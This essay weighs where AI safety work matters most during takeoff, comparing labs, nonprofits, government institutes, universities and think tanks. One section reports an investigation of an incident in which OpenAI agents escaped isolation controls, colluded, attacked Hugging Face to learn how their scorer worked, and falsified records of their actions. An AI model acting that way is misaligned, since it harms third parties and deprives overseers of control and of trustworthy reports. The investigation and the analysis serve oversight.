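A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects most safety labor, adjusted for quality, to be outside the leading company when it matters most. This includes many people now at frontier labs, because their employer will probably not be the leader. If three labs had equally large safety teams, two-thirds of those researchers would be outside the leading company, even before counting anyone at nonprofits, universities or government institutes. The commenter adds that the leader might also shut out some of its own safety staff.

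This weakens the case for joining a lab in order to be there when takeoff begins, especially if takeoff is fast. But the argument depends on how safety researchers are spread among the labs. If one company employed most of them and also took the lead, most of the labor could be inside that company.

It also doesn't show that a nonprofit is a better employer than a lab that has fallen behind. Researchers at the trailing lab can use its models and can also do exportable research. A nonprofit becomes more attractive if the leading lab gives outsiders its best models, because a researcher who left a trailing lab for a nonprofit could then have better AI help than before.

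### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR then publicly urged companies to let independent researchers investigate their most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

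OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an outside analysis, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The result was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt represented Redwood.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
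|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The attack is at its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| July 29 | OpenAI agrees on terms with METR and Redwood |
| August 16 | The investigators finish the last of three visits |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

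The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

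Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. Early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers. The investigation corrected that account, which matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

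The investigators' persistence also improved the evidence. After the first visit, they told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. Their roughly 285 records covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity, as OpenAI's own check later confirmed. They sent detailed requests for more, and the records they received on the third visit raised their coverage of message board activity to over 90%. They learned only then that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. They found falsification in about 7% of the records, all of it in small tests. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

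### Working by permission

The main objection to relying on nonprofits is that they see only what a lab lets them see. METR had wanted investigations to cover the motives behind an AI's misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, which covered the agents' reasoning but not how training shaped it. The agreement also left out whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the investigation's general scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators' private report had more than a hundred.

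In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one reader praises the investigators' work but argues against calling such a report independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader suggests that the law should require outside investigations of sufficiently severe incidents, on the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents.

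The investigators partly concede the point. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher.

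Two other readers offer reasonable replies. One considers the report much better than having only OpenAI's account, and the other points out that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient. The investigators had also secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and they state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. These protections make it harder for a company to pass off a heavily censored report as a complete one, but they don't help if the company never invites investigators in.

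The objection applies less to nonprofits' other work. A lab can end an evaluation by withdrawing access, but it can't stop a nonprofit from developing methods on public models or criticizing a published policy. An organization that does all three may still hold back criticism to protect its evaluations. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a METR employee writes that METR is generally not very adversarial toward labs day to day and has ways of applying pressure that it doesn't use. Another commenter thinks it would be very bad if evaluators had agreed not to complain publicly about inadequate access.

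Greenblatt has publicly questioned Anthropic and still worked inside OpenAI, so criticism doesn't shut a researcher out of every lab. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had invited one of its own harshest critics. Until labs commonly do that, some nonprofits should forgo privileged access so that they have no access to lose by speaking freely.

### What nonprofits can do in months or years

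The investigators published their report 44 days after the attack ended and 28 days after they agreed on terms. In a three-month takeoff, 44 days would be nearly half the total time. A less cooperative lab could have taken much longer to provide the data.

They were this fast only because AI did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule it out. In a fast takeoff, outsiders would have even more material to read and less time to check what an AI told them.

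A private warning can arrive sooner than a public report. The investigators sent OpenAI their first draft three days after they started, though its conclusions were tentative. A lab is more likely to act on a tentative warning if its staff already know and trust the people who sent it. METR had worked with OpenAI on the risk report that it published in May, two months before the attack. A nonprofit founded during a fast takeoff would have to build that kind of relationship while the takeoff was under way.

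A safeguard that needs another year of research is no use in a six-month takeoff, and even a finished one may fail if nobody has tried it on a lab's systems. Nonprofits that expect a fast takeoff should finish simple, inexpensive tools now and get a few lab employees to test them, even if a more ambitious project would eventually work better. Irving's case for unusual strategies is weaker in a fast takeoff, because a lab has little time to learn an unfamiliar approach.

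In a slow takeoff, those strategies have time to mature, and repeated evaluations become more valuable. A series of risk reports could show whether the labs' control over AI agents is keeping up with the agents' abilities, which a single report can't show because it covers only one moment. METR also wants companies to log misbehavior systematically. If the companies used the same definitions, outsiders could compare labs and notice when one kind of incident was becoming more common.

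Public criticism also needs time to work. A critic has to notice that a lab has weakened a commitment, and journalists, customers or legislators then have to care. Over several years, this pressure might make some of the access labs now grant voluntarily a legal duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects evaluators to get versions of models with minimal safeguards, according to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*.

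Without such a duty, a slow takeoff could make evaluators more dependent on the labs. After years of reports, a nonprofit might have committed most of its staff and funding to work that a few companies could end by withdrawing access.

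## The case for government safety institutes

A nonprofit needs a lab's permission to study the lab's unreleased models, but a government can require access by law. Governments can also slow takeoff, while labs, nonprofits and universities mostly have to work in whatever time there is. A lab that pauses alone may let its rivals overtake it. A law can make every developer in a country slow down together, and an international agreement can extend the same limits to developers abroad.

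Safety institutes only advise the presidents, ministers and legislatures who have the power to restrict AI development. Suppose a minister wants to ban the training of AI above some level of ability. Someone has to define the level, measure whether a new model exceeds it, and notice if a company has trained the model to do badly on the test. A minister without technical staff would have to rely on the companies for all of this. An institute is therefore most useful to a government that is willing to act but lacks the expertise to act well.

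### What governments would do in Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released Plan A, a scenario that the announcement of *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, sums it up in four principles. Governments buy time by preventing a runaway acceleration of AI research. Labs publish how they train their models. AI spreads widely, so that no company or government is far ahead of everyone else. Finally, if the deal collapses, the two countries destroy any data centers built since it was made, because the extra chips would otherwise make a new race faster than the old one.

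Plan A has no global regulator. Each government regulates its own companies and checks what the other country's companies are doing. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes the main steps and mentions inspectors, auditors, and red teams that attack a system's defenses to find weaknesses. It doesn't mention the other staff in the table, but the work would seem to require them.

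| Period | What the two governments do | Technical staff they need |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | License chip sales, trace existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit | Factory inspectors, investigators who can follow sales records, engineers who build monitoring devices |
| Early 2030s | Set a shared ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries | Evaluators who can tell how capable a model is |
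| Mid-2030s | Pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AI systems for alignment research | Red teams, data center security staff, people who monitor what the AI systems do |
| Around 2040 | Give AI the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons, if they are very certain that it is aligned | Researchers who can judge whether the evidence is good enough |

Kokotajlo's team thinks governments could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, since most are in very large data centers and many of the others can be found through sales records. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. The team expects the initial hardware to cost several billion dollars, and monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center.

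Undetected chips limit how long the delay can safely last. The planners estimate that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Secret projects also become easier to hide as chips and algorithms improve, and agreements between rivals tend to break down. The governments would therefore need to finish the alignment research within a decade or two.

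Kokotajlo expects that after two governments sign a treaty, hundreds of officials on each side will stay in constant contact, much as American and Soviet staff did during the Second World War. Many of them would have to understand AI well enough to notice when the other side was misleading them. His team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, he thinks there is roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

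### Plan B and the size of the American lead

In Plan B, the US government takes the danger seriously but has no such deal with China. It can still make American labs slow down, which in Greenblatt's version provides one to three years for safety work. That time depends on America's lead, so a rival could shorten it by stealing a model. Government staff would have to protect the labs from spies and estimate how close foreign developers were.

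The UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, and found that they did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If America's whole lead were only four to seven months, a government that wanted even one year for safety work would first have to lengthen it, perhaps by enforcing export controls on chips more strictly. The comparison covers only cyber abilities and released models, though, and American labs may have much better models internally.

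Kokotajlo has come to favor a route between the two plans, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match the rules. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. A lab that had been using 60% for research would have to cut that share by two-thirds. The government would then need people who could tell whether a lab was reporting research as work for customers.

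### The UK institute and the prime minister

AISI is part of the British government's science department. Its annual budget is about eight times the $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

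AISI tests leading models before release, but it can't compel companies to share them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the labs' goodwill, which may not be enough when another government objects, as the White House did for 17 days that autumn. They still consider the institute highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

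Some of its findings reach the top of government. Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that its 2026 results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview drew wide attention in the British and other governments, but he doesn't say which decisions they changed.

In a later test, AISI gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a cyber challenge that its experts had planned to use for several months. The model finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50, according to the Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* (TRT Haber, 2026). The tested version lacked the public model's safeguards against cyberattacks.

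AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the result before he spoke to a parliamentary committee on November 30, and published it the next day. The National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to act immediately and disconnect any system that didn't need to be online. The finding gave Britain a reason to strengthen its defenses, but OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards.

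On November 29, AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), also told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

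Burnham repeated the warning to the committee a day later and had the institute publish the letter. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and AISI will publish proposed international standards for the members to discuss.

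A warning that reaches the prime minister and then Parliament within about a day is hard to improve on. But Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered to have AISI evaluate their models, without ordering them to do anything. He hopes to have the compact signed in November 2027.

### The American center

The US government has more direct power over the frontier labs, because most of the leading ones are American, but its testing body, the Commerce Department's CAISI, is much weaker. In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. During Joe Biden's presidency, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the division, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación.

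According to the story, by November 2026 the center was tiny, had lost staff and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Even OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

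Meanwhile, in October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which repeats a report by The Information. An official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because testers who report to the president's advisers can warn them quickly, but outsiders won't know whether they did if the center publishes nothing.

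Britain therefore has the stronger institute, while the United States has more power over the companies. Another $10 million a year would double the American center's budget but increase AISI's by only about an eighth. Extra money and people could do the most good at the American center, if it can keep its staff and its leaders listen to them.

### What an institute can do in three months or ten years

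In a fast takeoff, an institute can help only if it already has access to the models, staff with security clearance and a direct line to whoever makes the decision. Three months is too short to negotiate access and clear new staff before testing begins. AISI would need access to the models a lab uses internally as well as those it plans to sell.

A government would also have to act under powers it already had, since a new law would probably come too late. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the United States could use the Defense Production Act to take over AI companies, though courts might disagree. An institute could still prepare by working out with ministers which test results would justify an order to stop training, and having lawyers draft the order. The government could then halt training within a day of a warning. Without that preparation, a minister who hears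 that a danger is possible but highly uncertain will find it easier to make a speech about it than to order a halt.

In a slow takeoff, an institute can build tools that other countries use. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already run Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organizations similar to AISI. If governments run the same tests, they can compare results, and they would need to do this to enforce a shared ceiling like Plan A's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest that AISI could research verification technology. They think it could be a neutral mediator in technical disputes because Britain isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

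If a model can finish in five hours a test that experts expected to last for months, as in the Astra result, an agreement on such standards that names particular tests may be out of date before anyone signs it. The agreement would last longer if it specified who tests the models, when, and who can replace a test that has become too easy.

The slow case also requires early preparation. Governments in Plan A reach their deal in the late 2020s, before the takeoff they want to delay, and the monitoring technology takes another year or two. An institute that waited for political agreement before starting work on that technology would use up at least a tenth of a ten-year delay. Under Plan B, the same wait could use up all the available time.

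### Whether governments would act on the advice

All of this depends on governments that want to slow down, and the American president has said he doesn't. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is a strong and smart president. Later that month he and several technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) prints its four commitments. Each company will:

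- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work

The accord is voluntary, and a RedState writer who spent thirty years in regulated industries notes that it doesn't specify what standards the companies have to meet. Its commitments give government testers no role. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported, but this falls far short of letting inspectors into each other's data centers.

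But political will can grow faster than a government can train experts. Burnham, who took office in July, told the committee in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue. A government that changes its mind after a disaster will need people who can say what to do next. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a deal and 15% with one. An institute that makes the deal one percentage point more likely would then reduce the total risk by about a third of a percentage point. That would be a large return on $80 million a year, though nobody knows whether an institute can change the odds by that much.

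Irving's experience gives some reason for hope. He says AISI now meets less friction inside government in many ways, because officials who saw it use its freedom to get results tended to give it more. He also says its staff have plenty of access to very senior decision makers. He may be putting this favorably, since he loves the institute and was trying to recruit his own successor when he wrote it. The American center's recent history suggests that an institute also needs a government that wants its results.

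A government that does act might gain too much power. Kokotajlo notes that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, would be extremely effective in domestic politics, and he sees a real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy. The reader who mentioned the Defense Production Act expects politicians to compete to offer the simplest answer to public anger at AI companies, which would be to take over the companies. The people the institute advises would then control the most capable AI.

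Plan A is meant to prevent this by leaving development to several companies in more than one country, letting others catch up, and publishing how everyone trains their models. A government powerful enough to enforce those rules might also be able to suspend them. An institute with a legal right to publish its findings would make it harder to suspend them quietly. American officials seem to have stopped their center's publications without much difficulty.

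Critics have also compared Plan A's chip controls to a "global panopticon", a comparison *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes. The controls would cover specialized chips that are made in a few factories and mostly used in enormous data centers, and the United States already restricts who can buy such chips. The controls would intrude on ordinary people much less than the word "panopticon" suggests.

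National competition is harder to deal with. Anthropic has argued that the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI is among the greatest threats to a successful transition. An official who agrees may want to keep a worrying test result secret, or may even see it as a reason for the United States to go faster. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification can't settle a dispute over relative power. Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan has no decision-making procedures, so it's unclear what would happen if the two governments disagreed about when to raise the ceiling.

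Although no institute can decide which country should lead, its testers could run the same tests on the same models as their Chinese counterparts, so that the governments would not have to argue about what the models can do. A government that intends to compete has reason to pay for this expertise too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy that aims to secure an American advantage while keeping other options open. The strategy includes technology to verify possible agreements, expertise in regulating AI and emergency plans. Officials who expect a race and those who hope for a deal could agree to hire many of the same technical staff now.

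## The case for academic groups

Academic groups will train many of the technical staff that governments and labs want to hire. A professor can also spend ten years on a theory even if it never improves a product. She can publish results that embarrass an AI company as long as she doesn't depend on it for money or models, and a judge or legislator may trust her because of that independence.

The benefits of academic research take years to arrive. Universities did much of the early work on neural networks and how to train them decades before companies could sell chatbots. Published results become reliable only after other researchers have had time to repeat them and find mistakes.

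Training researchers is also slow. In its annual survey of North American computing departments, the Computing Research Association found that the median program awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a typical professor would train four or five new researchers during a ten-year takeoff, and most would train none during a six-month one.

Academics' authority also takes time to have an effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites a survey in which the vast majority of American adults trusted scientists to act in the public's interest. That trust helps when a lawsuit or a bill takes three years to resolve, but a six-month takeoff could be over before the first hearing. Universities therefore have the most to offer in a slow takeoff. In that case, companies will probably fix the failures their customers notice, as Shlegeris expects,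 and academics can study the rest.

### Doctorates, conferences and chips

A doctorate in computer science takes about six years. In 2025, the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020 had 10,056 doctoral students. Those departments admitted at most 1,714 students in any of those years, so their 2025 enrollment equals almost six entering classes of that size.

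Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences need about three months to publish a paper. Most machine-learning researchers get around the delay by posting a preprint, a version that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed, so their results come out at once and only the review is late. In a three-month takeoff, reviewers would finish checking a paper submitted on the first day at about the time the takeoff ended.

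Computing power is a harder limit. Less than a decade ago, a researcher could train a language model on a handful of chips. By 2025 a frontier model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the publication Transformer. A training run that takes a lab three months on 100,000 chips would take a university with 100 of the same chips 250 years. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to United Nations University's summary of Stanford's AI Index. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studied the shift with two colleagues, told MIT Sloan that academics are getting priced out.

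Universities cannot train the most capable models, but they can still test many ideas for making models safer, because safety research often needs much less compute. Chen and colleagues, for example, used short training runs on a single chip.

Companies also hire most new AI PhDs. The figure usually cited is nearly 70%, which matches the 2020 data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share has since risen and then fallen. The counts below come from the Computing Research Association's survey and cover graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government.

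| Year | New AI doctorates | Went to industry | Went to academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Academia took nearly twice as many graduates in 2024 as in 2022, while industry took almost the same number. Stanford HAI considers this a challenge to the idea that universities are suffering a brain drain. But the recovery may already be over. The Computing Research Association found that industry's share of graduates in all computing fields rose from about 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while academia's fell from 40% to 33%. New enrollment in computer science doctorates also dropped by 15% in 2025, so both sectors may have fewer graduates to hire around 2031.

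### Whether safety research suffered by leaving universities

Safety researchers now work mostly in companies and nonprofits, and Transformer, a publication that covers AI, argues that their field has become insular as a result. Its most worrying evidence comes from OpenAI. A former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher said claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

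Outside the companies, the concern is groupthink, because many safety researchers share funders, offices and friends. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Some academics who study language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. Other researchers compare studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists were too ready to see what they hoped to find.

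Two studies of AI research in general also support the case for academic groups. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, from the Becker Friedman Institute, moving to large firms shifts young researchers' work from open science toward patents. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. But the people most likely to move are young and already highly cited, so some decline would be likely even if they stayed in academia, and their employers may keep their best work secret.

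The best reply is that universities weren't very welcoming to safety researchers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Much of the field also grew out of work at Yudkowsky's institute, founded 25 years ago, so it left academia less than the argument implies. Peer review in computer science also isn't always worth waiting for. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many have ChatGPT do the job that ICML, one of the main conferences, has condemned the practice.

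That explains why the field developed elsewhere, but it is a weaker excuse for avoiding academic criticism now that alignment is a popular subject in computer science departments. A nonprofit can post a preprint and submit the same paper to a conference, which takes only the time needed to write the paper properly. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they were too busy and didn't know how to write such papers. They also gave a more insular reason, that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them.

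Nobody in this debate has compared the quality of safety research done inside and outside universities, so the case rests mostly on anecdotes. Insularity also matters more in a slow takeoff. A mistaken idea shared across a small community could misdirect years of work if takeoff lasts ten years. If it lasts three months, a lab would do better with a quick opinion from a trusted colleague than with a careful review that arrives too late.

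### What a four-month lag allows

Academics can study very capable AI without a lab's permission because some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A university can retrain such a model, examine its internal workings and keep the same version for years, so that other groups can repeat its experiments. These models are good enough for serious work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used one of them, GLM-5.3, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a professor with a modest grant could afford.

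In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch has since found that open models lag further in particular skills, by six to seven months in cyberattacks and about seven in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

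*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, suggests that four months may be too optimistic. For each benchmark, it compares when a closed model first reached a given score with when an open one first matched it. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 matched several scores 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview reached them in September 2024. The analysis estimates the current lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily see. It suggests that some developers of open models may train on the public tests, but also gives reasons why the private figure might be too high, such as hosting companies running faulty versions of the open models.

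Even if the lag stayed at exactly four months, it would affect a two-year project very differently at different takeoff speeds.

| | Ten-year takeoff | Six-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the takeoff that the lag takes up | About 3% | About 67% |
| When a project begun on the first day ends | With eight years left | 18 months after takeoff is over |
| Latest start that still beats the end of takeoff | Eight years in | 18 months before takeoff begins |

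If the group uses the same model throughout, that model will be 28 months behind the best closed one by the time the project ends. The group can reduce this gap to four months by repeating its main experiments on the newest open model before publishing. In a ten-year takeoff, labs would then have years to use a result that was only slightly out of date. In a six-month takeoff, the group could still be testing a pre-takeoff model more than halfway through.

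A four-month lag also covers more progress when progress is faster. If AI improved ten times as fast, open models would be behind by the amount of progress that now takes forty months. AI could shorten the project itself, but people inside the labs would have better AI and so would probably speed up more.

### Work that is finished before a fast takeoff

Academics who expect a fast takeoff can still do useful work if they finish it beforehand. Labs and the AI systems they use for research can both adopt a published method or test. If a university group builds a good benchmark for a neglected failure now, a lab could later have a thousand AI agents like those of Chen and colleagues work on it.

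A test written before any AI could scheme also has the advantage that no scheming AI can have sabotaged it. But publishing the whole test would let developers train on it, and a model might then pass without being any safer. Academics could publish the method and some sample questions, and leave the rest with a government institute or an evaluator that labs already work with.

Theory is a riskier investment. A good theory might help a lab judge the hard-to-check research it needs before it hands its work over to AI systems. Much other theory would lose its value, because systems good enough to take over the research might rediscover an ordinary theorem in an afternoon. That favors theory that helps people decide whether to trust those systems, since people will need it before they can safely ask the systems for help.

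Universities can also influence a fast takeoff through their former students. In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs took jobs in industry. Academic research lost them, but they brought their training to companies that outsiders might find hard to join once takeoff begins. Probably few of them work on safety. A professor who persuades one more student to do so might help a fast takeoff go better, even if her own papers come too late.

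### Advice to university groups

Student groups recruit and train some of these people. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide written in early 2025, advises group organizers to favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two or three years. It recommends selective training programs and small gatherings over large events. Students with technical skills who would need more than three years to contribute could work on AI governance instead, where there is less to learn before reaching the frontier. The guide also advises organizers who do valuable research not to give it up for organizing.

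The reasoning is that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely. The guide drew partly on Kokotajlo's then-current forecast, which had a median of 2027. The guide's two-to-three-year window closes between early 2027 and early 2028, so a group that agreed with it then should now be devoting very few resources to beginners.

One commenter thinks the guide underrates undergraduates. The commenter writes that people with little experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety, so undergraduates may be the better choice if the aim is a big contribution within two years. Another commenter regrets much of the time spent starting a club in college and believes direct work has done significantly more good.

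This advice is about timelines and applies only partly to takeoff speed. If takeoff begins in two years and lasts ten, a student now starting a six-year doctorate will graduate four years into it, with up to six years left to use her training. Organizers following the guide would pass her over, although she might do her most valuable work in that period. If takeoff begins in twelve years and lasts three months, she has no need to hurry, but before takeoff starts she has to finish her research and find a position where she can use it. The advice fits best if takeoff comes soon and is fast.

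Organizers can't be sure how long timelines are or how fast takeoff will be. The guide advises them to write down how the group works and train successors, because timelines could be longer than they think and reviving a defunct group is much harder than handing over an active one. The possibility of a slow takeoff is another reason to keep the group going.

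## The case for policy think tanks

Policy think tanks can't test unreleased models or give orders to an AI lab, so their work matters only if someone else uses it. A legislator might copy a clause from a think tank's proposal into a bill, or an official might turn to an old report in a crisis because nothing else is ready.

A draft law is the easiest think tank product to use because Congress can copy all or part of it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would require permits based on independent audits, monitor AI hardware, change liability rules, set up a dedicated government office and create emergency powers.

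Other think tanks help officials understand existing and pending laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills on advanced AI in California, New York and Michigan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares California's law with New York's bill, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines what Congress could learn from state and foreign rules. A legislator's aide with two days to read a bill may find a comparison chart more useful than a book.

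Think tanks also train people who later work in government. An analyst who joins a senator's staff after two years of work on chip controls can spot a bad definition without asking anyone.

Policy think tanks don't all want the same laws. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed New York's bill in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. It pointed out that even Jack Clark of Anthropic, which generally supports regulation, had found some of the bill's key definitions too broad or unclear.

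### The RAISE Act, from draft to law

In a slow takeoff, think tanks have time to get a law passed and then improve it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took about 28 months from first draft to its effective date of January 1, 2027.

Its author, Alex Bores, is a state assembly member with a master's degree in computer science. He says his first draft, which he sent to all the major developers, dates from August 2024, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). The next month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a similar bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed.

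Bores tried to keep his bill from failing as SB 1047 had. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* describes his early 2025 draft, which would have required companies to write safety plans and have outsiders audit them, and barred them from punishing employees who reported a danger. But Bores left out SB 1047's requirement that a company be able to shut its model down, which critics had called a threat to open models. He introduced the bill in March 2025. About a month before the legislative session ended, he said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The RAISE Act* that he had adopted "probably 90%" of the changes industry had sent him.

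The legislature passed the bill in June. Outside groups had campaigned for it, including The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and Encode AI, whose vice president of public policy defended it in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. But outside groups most clearly influenced the final wording through California.

After the veto, California passed a milder law, SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, according to the California State Assembly. Amendments in July 2025 drew on recommendations from a state working group of experts, according to Encode AI (2025). In December, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, as Issie Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Encode had therefore helped write the text that Hochul used to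 weaken a stronger bill Encode supported. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that a law meant as a floor would become a ceiling. A think tank that helps one state reach a compromise should expect opponents in the next state to treat that compromise as the most they will accept.

| | Legislature's bill, 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | Spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
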